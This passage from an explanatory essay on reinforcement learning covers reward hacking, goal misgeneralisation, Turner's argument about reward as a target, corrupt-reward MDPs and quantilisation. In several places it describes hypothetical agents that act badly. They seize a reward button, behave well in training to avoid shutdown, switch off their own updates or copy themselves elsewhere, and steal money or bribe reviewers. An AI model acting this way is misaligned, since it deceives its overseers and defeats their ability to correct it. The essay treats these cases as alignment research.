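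This is little help to a designer, because the substitute may differ from the intended reward by only a few ties, and the construction starts from the intended reward, which the designer doesn't have. The 2022 paper recommends using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking the policy before deployment.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the analysis to planning. A planning agent uses a world model, an estimate of the transition probabilities, to predict where each policy will lead. Even if an oracle scored every imagined outcome correctly, the agent could choose a bad policy because it predicted the wrong outcome. The paper calls a world model exploitable if it ranks a worse policy above a better one. Over all stochastic policies, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or the comparison is trivial.

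The earlier proof doesn't apply here because total reward is not linear in the transition probabilities. The new proof compares the direction of policy change that improves total reward fastest under the model with the direction that improves it fastest in reality. If the two directions differ at some policy, some small change to that policy looks like an improvement under the model but makes the policy worse in reality, or the reverse. If they agree at every policy, the model ranks all policies correctly.

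For planning, the paper also limits the size of the mistakes. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any set of next states. The model and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each, in opposite directions, as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

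For $\varepsilon = 1$, the most an agent can earn in one step, this simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A model with an error of 1 percent is safe up to a horizon of 11 steps. To be safe up to 101 steps, the model's error must be a hundred times smaller, or 0.01 percent.

### Can a reward express the goal at all?

A correct oracle is possible only if some reward expresses what the designers want. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal and what the reward can be based on.

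Abel and colleagues consider Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each definition, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples has two states, two actions and a single unacceptable policy. Suppose a robot passes a front door and a back door on its rounds and can lock each door or leave it open. Its owner never wants both doors open but is equally happy with the other three policies, so all three should be optimal. Since the owner accepts the front door locked or open when the back door is locked, the reward must make both actions equally good at the front door. The same argument applies to the back door, so leaving both doors open is also optimal.

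The owner can avoid this problem by specifying the goal less exactly. A reward of 1 for each locked door ranks the unacceptable policy last, though it no longer treats the other three as equal. Or the designers can add the position of the front door to the state and penalise the robot for leaving the back door open only if the front door is also open. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that check whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment, and construct one if it does.

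*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives two more examples of goals that a Markov reward cannot express. One is "always go in the same direction", because if always going left and always going right are both optimal, so is switching between them. The other is playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A reward cannot make this the only optimal policy, because a mixture of the three moves is optimal only if each move is optimal by itself.

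Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of rational choice from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the preferences favour one or count them as equally good.
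- **Transitivity:** preferences don't run in a circle.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity:** if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

Preferences that satisfy these axioms have a utility function $u$, and the designers can reward each step $t$ after a history $h$ with the change in utility it brings, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. These changes add up to the utility of the whole history. But computing the reward may require remembering the whole history.

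A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. If the same step comes before two different histories, it must scale the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, whatever those histories contain. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ such that

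$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

with the empty history worth 0.

Consider an owner who wants a robot to water a plant once but not twice. Watering it once is better than doing nothing, so $r(\text{water})$ is positive. By the formula, watering it twice is worth $r(\text{water}) + \gamma\, r(\text{water})$, which is at least as much as watering it once. No Markov reward can express the owner's preference unless the robot's observations show whether the plant is already wet. A reward that depends on the whole history can express it by being positive for the first watering and negative for the second.

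The other axioms are harder to work around. Bowling and colleagues mention virtues such as justice and mercy, which some philosophers consider incomparable. If two outcomes are incomparable, an oracle can't score them correctly, because any two scores imply either that one outcome is better or that both are equally good. The independence axiom rules out some kinds of risk aversion. So for some goals, a correct oracle may be impossible even in principle.

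### What would the oracle judge, and for whom?

Someone must still decide what the oracle scores. If it scores only the state of the house, it can't distinguish a robot that removed the rubbish from one that threw it into a neighbour's garden. It could if it also scored the state of the garden, or if it scored histories, as some designs against tampering do.

Scoring single actions requires a more capable oracle. The right score for a chess move depends on how the game can go from there, so an oracle that scored every move by its long-run value would already have to work out how to play, leaving the agent only to pick the move with the highest score. Abel and colleagues also cite evidence that when people score actions, the rewards they give depend on the agent's whole policy. For example, a trainer might praise a robot for improving and stop once it is reliably good. A robot that maximises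 total praise could then gain by getting worse and improving again.

The oracle's rewards also have to match someone's judgement. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between goals whose reward the agent could compute from its own observations and goals held by a designer, who may observe different things. With several people, a single number has to reflect how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. Neth's model rests on the assumption that someone has solved this problem, and so does an unhackable oracle.

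People's judgements also change. Imagine that a robot redecorates a house and the owner dislikes the result at first but likes it a year later, partly because the robot has persuaded them. An oracle that uses the first opinion rewards the robot for sticking to familiar tastes. One that uses the later opinion also rewards persuasion, and the robot has to wait a year for its reward. Making the oracle tamper-proof doesn't solve this problem, because if the reward depends partly on the owner's satisfaction, changing the owner's mind is an allowed way to change the reward. The designers have to decide which changes of mind should count before they can say what the correct reward is.

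### Could one oracle score everything?

The blog post *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) argues that for complex goals in a complex world, nobody can build in a function that gives a consistent value to every possible state. Its test case is an agent that should maximise paperclips in the far future. That goal takes one sentence to state, but the designers must still decide what the function takes as input.

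If the reward function takes the agent's observations as input, its designers need to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like. The agent also stops getting reward for paperclips when it looks away from them, so it may stare at the ones it has instead of making more. Adding or repairing a sensor changes the input and can break the function.

If the reward function takes the agent's own model of the world as input, it can still count paperclips that are out of sight. But to write that function, the designers must understand the internal representations of a future system that may be far more intelligent than they are. And if the agent learns something that reorganises how it represents the world, a fixed function may no longer identify paperclips.

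A commenter on a forum copy of the post *AGI will have learnt utility functions* objects to its use of AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, as the standard example. The commenter points out that AIXI receives its reward through an input channel and so has no built-in utility function. An external oracle would supply reward in the same way and wouldn't need to read the agent's internal representations. But it would still need its own reliable way of recognising paperclips, and a planning agent would still have to predict scores for outcomes that hadn't happened yet.

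The post concludes that capable agents will have to learn their reward functions from examples. It adds that people could correct a learned function after deployment by supplying better data, and that the function might generalise about as well as the agent's other abilities if both used similar neural networks. But this approach gives up the aim of a reward function that is correct in every situation.

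The post acknowledges that the argument is much weaker for narrow tasks such as chess and Go, where a program can easily compute the goal. A program that plans still needs to estimate the value of unfinished games. The chess computer Deep Blue used a handcrafted formula for this, and AlphaGo used a neural network, but the rules of each game already defined a win.

How far this reply extends depends on what the agent can do as well as on the task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* argues that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable when people judge the agent by their broader values. This theorem requires a large set of policies. A chess program that can only submit legal moves can't hurt anyone, so its reward doesn't need to mention harm. If the same program can also run commands on a computer network and is rewarded for winning, it will get more reward for a win that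 used stolen computing power than for an honest loss.

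## Would an agent trained on perfect rewards come to pursue what they reward?

An agent trained on perfect rewards would not necessarily come to pursue what they reward. Suppose the designers have an unhackable oracle, so every reward in training is correct. The finished agent contains a policy that scored well in the situations it met during training, rather than a copy of the oracle, and the oracle has scored only those situations. If two goals lead to the same behavior in all of them, an agent earns the same reward whichever goal it pursues. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent then competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

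*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) relates this to outer and inner alignment, two common terms in AI safety. Outer alignment means the training reward matches what the designers want, and inner alignment means the goal the agent ends up pursuing matches that reward. An unhackable oracle guarantees outer alignment by definition, but it does not guarantee inner alignment.

### Two features that always coincide

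Imagine a robot that takes out the rubbish. During training, all the rubbish comes in red bags, and nothing else does. The oracle gives 1 for taking out rubbish and 0 for taking out anything else. The robot estimates the reward for taking out an object as

$$v = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2,$$

where $x_1$ is 1 for rubbish and 0 for anything else. The second input, $x_2$, measures redness. Since colour is easier to detect than contents, let it be 3 for a red bag and 0 otherwise. The estimates are then perfect for every object in training as long as $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$. The weights $(1, 0)$ respond only to rubbish, the weights $(0, \tfrac{1}{3})$ respond only to red bags, and infinitely many mixtures fit the rewards equally well.

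Which weights the robot learns depends on its learning algorithm. Gradient descent, the standard method, changes each weight in proportion to its input. If both weights start at zero, $w_2$ grows three times as fast as $w_1$, and learning stops at $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.3$. The error is now zero, so further correct rewards of the same kind don't change the weights. If somebody then leaves a red bag of laundry beside a blue bag of rubbish, the robot's estimates are 0.9 for the laundry and 0.1 for the rubbish, so it throws out the laundry.

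### The coin and the anti-expert

Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers trained neural networks on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

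An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment, their agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. A program that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50 percent. In another replication, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent's average reward hardly changed.

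This differs from reward gaming, where an agent such as the racing boat scores well on a bad reward function. The CoinRun agent scores badly on the same correct reward it was trained on.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. For Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels helped greatly. Shah and colleagues' agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins scattered over just the last fifth of each level. But both teams knew which two features had coincided. It is harder to vary a feature that nobody has noticed, and sometimes it isn't obvious which goal the training rewards should have taught. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. The training rewards fit either choice, but the agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials (leaving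 out those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem).

Shah and colleagues report a case that nobody had designed to fail. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It received a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative reward for each wrong one, and it could observe its past rewards. In training, it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow this partner. For the test, the researchers substituted an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it and kept collecting penalties. Over 100 random seeds, it did far worse on average than a random policy. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it merely got stuck, and it lost much less reward than when it competently followed the wrong partner.

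### What later work has found

These demonstrations are several years old, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation. They show that the failure is possible but provide little evidence of how common it is, because researchers deliberately set up many of the examples.

A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally how training on one goal can produce an agent that pursues another. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some situation outside training, every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly on the first. If training on the first goal can produce any capable agent that is optimal in the training situations, it can produce one that pursues the second goal.

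Training can produce an agent that pursues a different goal from the rewarded one even if the two sometimes conflict during training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where it is nearly always in the top-left corner. Let the total reward in each maze lie between 0 and 1, let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes in which going to the corner conflicts with finding the cheese, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far below the best average reward training may stop. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can return a policy that always goes to the corner, because this policy loses at most 1 in each conflicting maze and so at most $\alpha$ on average. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in a thousand, training that stops within 0.001 of the best average can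 still return this policy.

Their remedy is to minimise the worst regret over all mazes instead of maximising the average reward. An adversary keeps choosing mazes in which the current policy loses the most, so if the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese out of the corner. Since the agent can see which maze it is in, some policy is optimal in every maze and so has zero regret. Any policy whose worst regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ on average after deployment, whatever mix of those mazes it meets. In gridworld experiments, agents trained with existing methods based on this idea misgeneralised less than agents trained in the ordinary way on random levels, but the methods didn't always find such a policy.

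The theorem assumes that the reward is reliable even in rare, strange levels, where a hand-written reward is likely to be wrong. An unhackable oracle would give reliable rewards in those levels, but the designers would still have to be able to create the levels during training.

Predicting which goal an agent will learn would also help. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a forecasting problem and studies agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. According to the paper, researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's later behavior.

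### Does the reward become the aim?

In these experiments, the wrong goal was a feature of the world, such as a corner or a partner. An agent might instead learn to pursue the reward itself. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this is not the default outcome. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses to get the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

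In Turner's argument, the learning algorithm uses reward to make a network more likely to take certain actions in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a bin. The AI gets each reward by recognising trash and picking it up, so training strengthens those habits. The AI may later work out that the button causes the updates, but it has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so this knowledge alone gives it no motive to press the button.

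One objection is that training selects agents for high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the only rewarded object is also the only red one, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected people for reproductive fitness without making fitness their aim.

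Another objection is that reinforcement learning provably converges, under certain conditions, on the policy with the most reward. Turner answers that these conditions don't hold for agents in the real world, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. He also allows that reward may become a secondary motive. If an agent's early decisions already depend on expected reward, training can strengthen that dependence.

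### An agent that wants the button pressed

Turner's essay deals mainly with model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly. The opposite conclusion may hold for model-based agents, which plan with a world model and use a learned value function to estimate how good each plan's result would be. Suppose such an agent's only source of reward is a button on the wall, which a person presses in full view of the agent. The press is a conspicuous event just before every reward, so the value function soon rates it highly, and the agent favours plans that end with a press.

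An agent may come to pursue presses of a reward button after only a few of them, much as one good meal can be enough to make someone return to a restaurant. If the person with the button then promises to press it in return for a working app, the agent has a reason to write the app, but only as a means of getting the button pressed.

The agent may at first value the wrong thing, perhaps any red button. If it keeps learning, it will find that other red buttons bring no reward and lower its estimate of their value. It will then learn to pursue the real button, but not necessarily the electrical signal behind it. The agent could understand the wiring and still not want to short-circuit it, because it judges that plan by its present values, just as people can understand how cocaine works and decline to try it. If it did short-circuit the wire once, the reward would raise its estimate of that action's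 value, and it would probably do it again.

This argument is based on how such algorithms work rather than on an experiment. It assumes that the agent has no stronger motive from another source. It is also not a reason to use reward buttons, because an agent that wants the button pressed has a reason to seize control of it as soon as it can.

### Where the two arguments part

The first difference is the algorithm. In PPO, one network (the actor) chooses actions, while another (the critic) estimates future reward and helps train the actor. Langosco and colleagues showed that the two can learn different goals. Their critic gave high values to the end of a CoinRun level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot the critic rated highest. An agent that planned using this critic would presumably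 have stopped at the wall. Neither network had learned the goal of reaching the coin, so planning may only change which wrong goal an agent pursues.

The arguments also differ in what the agent notices when it is rewarded. In Turner's example, the AI is attending to the trash when the reward arrives, whereas the planning agent watches the button being pressed. Turner suggests keeping the button away from an AI until the AI can predict what pressing it would do. The designers of a planning agent could similarly pause the agent after it sends an email, score the email out of its sight, and restart it as the reward arrives. The agent would then be more likely to value sending the email than the act of scoring.

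An agent that already cares about putting trash away may foresee that pressing the button would train it to care about the button instead. Less trash would then reach the bin, so it leaves the button alone. But the same foresight gives it a reason to control the button so that nobody else can change its values, a point Turner credits to the researcher Quintin Pope. An agent could therefore tamper with its reward process without caring about reward at all.

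### A difference that a perfect oracle hides

While the oracle is unhackable, observed and intended reward are equal in every state, so any given policy does as well at "do what the oracle values" as at "make the oracle's output high." Turner's test for a reward optimizer cannot distinguish these goals either, because the agent never gets to choose between reward without the task and the task without reward.

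This ambiguity is harder to remove than the one in CoinRun, where the researchers could move the coin. If the two goals agree in every possible situation, more varied training doesn't help, and an adversary that searches for high regret won't find any. Letting the agent tamper with a second, insecure reward channel and having the oracle penalise it for doing so wouldn't tell the two goals apart either, because an agent whose only goal is a high output from the oracle would also learn to leave the insecure channel alone.

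The two goals lead to different behavior when the oracle fails, because only an agent that pursues high scores has a reason to seek out a state that the oracle scores too highly. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding system whose real goal is to make people click "merge" on its work. It behaves as intended as long as writing useful code is the best way to get clicks. Once it is capable enough to steal money and bribe the reviewers, it no longer needs to write useful code.

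### Could an oracle that keeps running correct the goal?

The rubbish robot could come to pursue what the oracle rewards. When the robot throws out the laundry, the oracle gives it a reward of 0. The only weights that fit both this reward and the earlier ones are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. If the robot keeps learning, it will eventually judge both red and blue bags correctly, and someone can retrieve the laundry.

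The rewards must change the policy, though. The agent that followed the anti-expert could observe its penalties, but training had ended, so they no longer updated its network. David Silver and Richard Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) proposes agents that keep learning from experience, with a reward that adapts to feedback from users. Such an agent could correct a wrong goal after a bad result, if the result was reversible.

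Shah and colleagues tested continual learning in a gridworld with up to ten trees, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops. New trees appear more often when more are standing. By their formula, the chance of a new tree at each step is about 29 percent with nine trees left, 9 percent with one, and one in a million with none. At first the agent was so unskilled that chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it was skilled enough, it cleared most copies of the grid and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. In a second version, which also had correct rewards, the researchers set the chance of regrowth on an empty grid to zero. The trees died out and the agent never recovered.

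Correction also fails if the agent resists it. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that has a wrong goal but knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly. It behaves exactly as intended during training, so even a perfect oracle gives it high scores, and its goal goes uncorrected. It can wait for a chance to do something that later rewards can't undo.

With enough access, such an agent could avoid further training without attacking the oracle. Making the oracle tamper-proof protects the scores but doesn't ensure that the agent keeps learning from them. The agent could switch off its own updates or copy itself to another computer, where the copy would keep the agent's goal and receive no further rewards from the oracle.

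## If some rewards are false, can an agent still learn the true ones?

An agent can learn the true rewards only if it knows something about how the observed ones might be false. If any state could be giving any false reward, more experience doesn't help. If only a few states can give false rewards, the agent may be able to work out the true ones by checking each state's reward from other states. If it can't, it can still limit its losses by not insisting on the highest reward it has seen.

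### The corrupt-reward MDP

Everitt and colleagues (2017) call an MDP with a corruption function $C_s$ a corrupt-reward MDP. The function is fixed, so a state that gives a false reward gives the same one on every visit. The agent always knows its current state and the observed reward, but it never sees the true reward.

The agent also doesn't know which corrupt-reward MDP it is in. The theory therefore considers a whole class $\mathcal{M}$ of possible ones and judges a policy by the member of the class in which it does worst. A policy here may depend on everything the agent has observed so far, so it includes the agent's way of learning. If $G_t(\mu,\pi)$ is the total true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect over $t$ steps in environment $\mu$, the worst-case regret is

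$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\pi,t) = \max_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}\Big[\max_{\pi'} G_t(\mu,\pi') - G_t(\mu,\pi)\Big].$$

### Why more experience doesn't help

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) describes a game with two buttons, exactly one of which pays a point, and a scorekeeper who reports what each press paid. After four rounds, the reports flip. Either the buttons have swapped, or the scorekeeper has begun to report the opposite of every result. Both explanations predict the same reports in every later round, so the player can't find out which is right by playing on.

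Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem extends this to all corrupt-reward MDPs. Suppose the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, with rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Take any environment $\mu$ in the class and build its mirror image $\mu^-$ by flipping the true reward and the corruption together:

$$\dot{R}^-(s) = 1 - \dot{R}(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x).$$

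The two flips cancel, so the agent observes the same reward in both environments:

$$C^-_s\big(\dot{R}^-(s)\big) = C_s\big(1-(1-\dot{R}(s))\big) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big).$$

Any policy behaves the same way in $\mu$ and its mirror image, because the observations are the same in both. If it collects a true reward of $G$ in $\mu$ over $t$ steps, it collects $t - G$ in the mirror image.

Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least reward any policy can collect in $\mu$. The policy that does worst in $\mu$ does best in the mirror image, where it collects $t - m$. Our policy's regret is therefore $M - G$ in $\mu$ and $(t-m)-(t-G) = G - m$ in the mirror image. These add up to $M - m$ for every policy, so at least one is $(M-m)/2$ or more. The largest regret any policy could have in $\mu$ is also $M - m$. If we choose the $\mu$ with the largest $M - m$, it follows that every policy's worst-case regret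 is at least half that of the worst policy.

A house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower can't solve the problem by distrusting the reward it gets there and baking cakes instead. For all it knows, the reward for baking cakes is false and the reward for showering is correct.

The theorem depends on allowing every corruption function, including ones nobody would expect in practice. It does not show how well an agent can do once its designers rule some out.

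### Treating reward as evidence

One proposal is to build an agent that treats its observed reward as evidence about the true reward instead of maximising it. Such an agent would avoid the shower if it concluded that the reward there was probably false. Everitt and colleagues compare a Bayesian agent of this kind, which maximises expected true reward given its beliefs, with a standard agent that maximises expected observed reward. They give both agents favourable conditions:

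- **Limited corruption:** some states are safe, meaning that their rewards are correct, and at most $q$ of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt.
- **Freedom of movement:** the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay wherever it likes.
- **Plentiful reward:** for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$. At least half of them, for example, are worth ½ or more.

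Both agents can still fail almost completely when $q$ is only 2. Imagine ten risky rooms whose observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Once the agent has visited them all, further visits provide no new information. The standard agent settles in the room that shows 1. But perhaps that room is really worth 0.1, the room that shows 0.1 is really worth 1, and the other eight rewards are correct. Only two rooms are corrupt, and high rewards are as common as before. The agent earns 0.1 per step when it could have earned 1, so its average regret is 0.9. With $|\mathcal{S}^{\text{risky}}|$ risky states, the average regret approaches

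$$1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}^{\text{risky}}|}.$$

If the Bayesian agent finds a reward of 1 suspicious, it might instead choose the room that shows 0.9. But in some environment, that room is the worst and the room that shows 0.1 is the best. If the agent distrusts high rewards enough to pick the room that shows 0.1, it fails in the environment where every reward is correct. The proof only requires that the agent's initial beliefs lead it to prefer one room to all the others, and nearly all initial beliefs do.

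This result is about the worst case. A Bayesian agent whose initial beliefs matched the true frequency of each kind of corruption would do as well on average as any agent could with the same data. But the agent's observations can't correct those beliefs if they are wrong, so its designers have to get them right in advance.

### Judging a state from elsewhere

In standard reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If a corrupt state shows an inflated reward, the agent therefore never gets evidence against it. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback as a remedy. While the agent is in state $s$, it receives a report about a randomly chosen state $s'$, which may differ from $s$. The report is either a reward, $\hat{R}_s(s')$, or a blank if $s'$ can't be judged from $s$.

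Corruption now depends on the agent's state when it receives a report about rewards. A corrupt state may give false reports about any state, while a sound state always gives correct ones. This assumption fits cases where a sensor is faulty. If the shower short-circuits the robot's electronics, the robot can still go to the kitchen and ask someone there whether it should be in the shower.

Suppose the kitchen and the shower are the only states, each is worth 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one is corrupt. In both rooms, it observes a value of 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. If either value were false, both rooms would have to be corrupt, so both values must be true. A standard agent can't make this comparison because it observes each room's value only in that room.

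| | Reports in the kitchen (kitchen, shower) | Reports in the shower (kitchen, shower) | Possible true rewards (kitchen, shower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Standard feedback | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With standard feedback, the robot can rule out only the case where both reports are false. It can't determine whether the shower is worth anything.

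Two reports were enough in this example because they agreed. If they had disagreed, the robot couldn't have known which to believe. The general theorem therefore requires the agent to have reports on every state from either at least one safe state, whose report is correct by assumption, or more than $2q$ states. In the second case, at most $q$ reports are false, so the agent can rely on the majority.

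A standard agent has only one vantage point on each state, the state itself. Since one is more than $2q$ only when $q$ is zero, standard reinforcement learning meets the condition only if every state is safe or no state is corrupt, and in both cases there is no corruption to deal with.

When the condition does hold, the agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time. The proof uses an agent that wanders at random until it has received every available report, which takes at most $4D|\mathcal{A}|^{2D}|\mathcal{S}|^3$ steps on average. For a problem with a diameter of 10, 20 states and 4 actions, that bound is about $3.5 \times 10^{17}$ steps, though an agent that planned its route should need far fewer. After that, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with known rewards, and an algorithm such as UCRL2 can bring its average regret to zero. Everitt and colleagues show that the Bayesian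 agent's average regret also falls to zero under these conditions.

They then ask which ways of teaching an agent meet the condition. If people carefully evaluate situations for the agent whenever it is back in the laboratory, the laboratory can serve as the safe state. An agent that learns values from stories can hear about almost any situation from almost anywhere, so it may hear about each one from enough places to judge its value by a vote. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward by watching a person who knows it, is less secure because the person's choices mostly reveal the value of states a few steps away.

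The paper gives an example with two states, in which the agent always sees the person trying to stay in state 2. The person may prefer state 2 and manage to stay there only half the time. Or the agent may misperceive actions in state 2, and the person may be trying to leave and succeeding half the time. Both explanations fit everything the agent can observe. If the agent considers misperception less likely, it stays in state 2 forever, which is the worst possible outcome if the person wanted to leave.

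Decoupled feedback doesn't help when the error comes from the supervisor rather than from the state in which the agent receives the feedback. A supervisor who wrongly believes that showering is good for robots will give the same wrong answer in every room, so taking a vote among the answers won't correct it. Everitt and colleagues accept that such errors need a different analysis. Without some limit on corruption, the no-free-lunch argument applies to decoupled feedback too, since all the states might be corrupt in the same way.

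The theorems also assume that the agent draws the right conclusion from the extra data. Nik Khah tested this by giving language models one verified record, which stated the real result of one round beside the scorekeeper's report. A scorekeeper who starts lying in this game lies in every later round, so one record is enough to tell whether the scorekeeper is lying. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, recognised a lying scorekeeper every time. But when the scorekeeper was honest and nothing in the game had changed, it still called the scorekeeper a liar 38 percent of the time. It was always right in that situation when the prompt stated the answer, so it could read the question. Its accuracy also depended on which round the record described, which should make no difference. The models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so newer models that are allowed to reason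 may do better.

### Rewards that stand out from their neighbours

An agent can sometimes find corrupt states without decoupled feedback if its designers know that the true reward changes gradually from one state to the next. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume a measure of distance $d$ such that the true rewards of any two states differ by no more than the distance between them:

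$$|\dot{R}(x) - \dot{R}(y)| \le d(x,y).$$

Corrupt states must break this rule more badly than any sound state appears to. The algorithm ranks the states by how badly they break it, then marks them as corrupt from the worst down, stopping when it reaches one that is consistent with all the other unmarked states.

In one gridworld, the true reward falls from 10 at the goal to 6 at the far side. Two corner tiles have a true reward of 6 but show 11, while the tiles next to them show only 6 or 7. An agent trained with PPO on the observed rewards went to one of these corners and collected a true reward of 48, although it observed 73. With the detection algorithm, which replaced each suspect reward with the lowest value consistent with its neighbours, the agent collected a true reward of 64, the maximum possible. It needed 57,000 episodes, compared with about 31,000 for an agent that could see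 the true rewards. The guarantee requires that at least one optimal policy avoids every corrupt state, but the method also worked in a second gridworld where every optimal route crossed one.

The designers have to supply the distance measure, so they must already know a lot about the true reward. The method would also miss corruption that rises gently over a whole region. Where the true reward changes sharply, as at the edge of a cliff, the smoothness assumption fails and the algorithm may mark uncorrupted states as corrupt.

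### Quantilisation

An agent that can't cross-check its rewards at all can still reduce the damage by optimising less hard. A quantilising agent chooses at random among the states that look good instead of going to the one that looks best. Everitt and colleagues take this idea from Jessica Taylor. In the simple version, the agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least a threshold $\delta$, picks one of them with equal probability and stays there. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, where a random choice is very likely to be safe even though nobody has inspected the apples.

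The guarantee uses the same favourable conditions that failed to save the other two agents. Since high rewards are plentiful, the list contains at least $(1-\delta)|\mathcal{S}|$ states. At most $q$ of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth nothing. Every other state on the list is worth at least $\delta$. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)|\mathcal{S}|}\right).$$

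A high threshold means better rewards in the sound states, but it shortens the list and makes the corrupt states a larger share of it. The best compromise is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|\mathcal{S}|}$, which gives an average regret of at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|\mathcal{S}|}\right)^2.$$

If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the regret bound is about 0.06, whereas the standard and Bayesian agents could have a regret close to 1. The bound rises quickly with the share of corrupt states, to 0.19 at 1 percent and 0.53 at 10 percent.

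The random exploration that most reinforcement learning agents already do doesn't protect them in the same way. Suppose an agent has a hundred actions. One leads to a sound state worth 0.99, and the other ninety-nine lead to a corrupt state that shows a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent usually takes the action that looks best, which leads to the corrupt state, and its occasional random actions nearly always lead there too. A soft-max agent, which favours actions in proportion to how good they look, has the same problem, so both have a regret close to 0.99. The quantilising agent chooses between the two states, not among the hundred actions, so it ends up in the sound state half the time and its regret is about 0.5.

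Randomness helps only because corrupt states tend to be the ones an agent seeks out. If corrupt states were scattered at random and didn't look especially good, the agent would gain nothing by choosing at random. In the boat race, circling the lagoon raised the score only modestly, so Everitt and colleagues suggest that a quantilising agent could accept a score about a fifth lower and choose from many policies that win the race.

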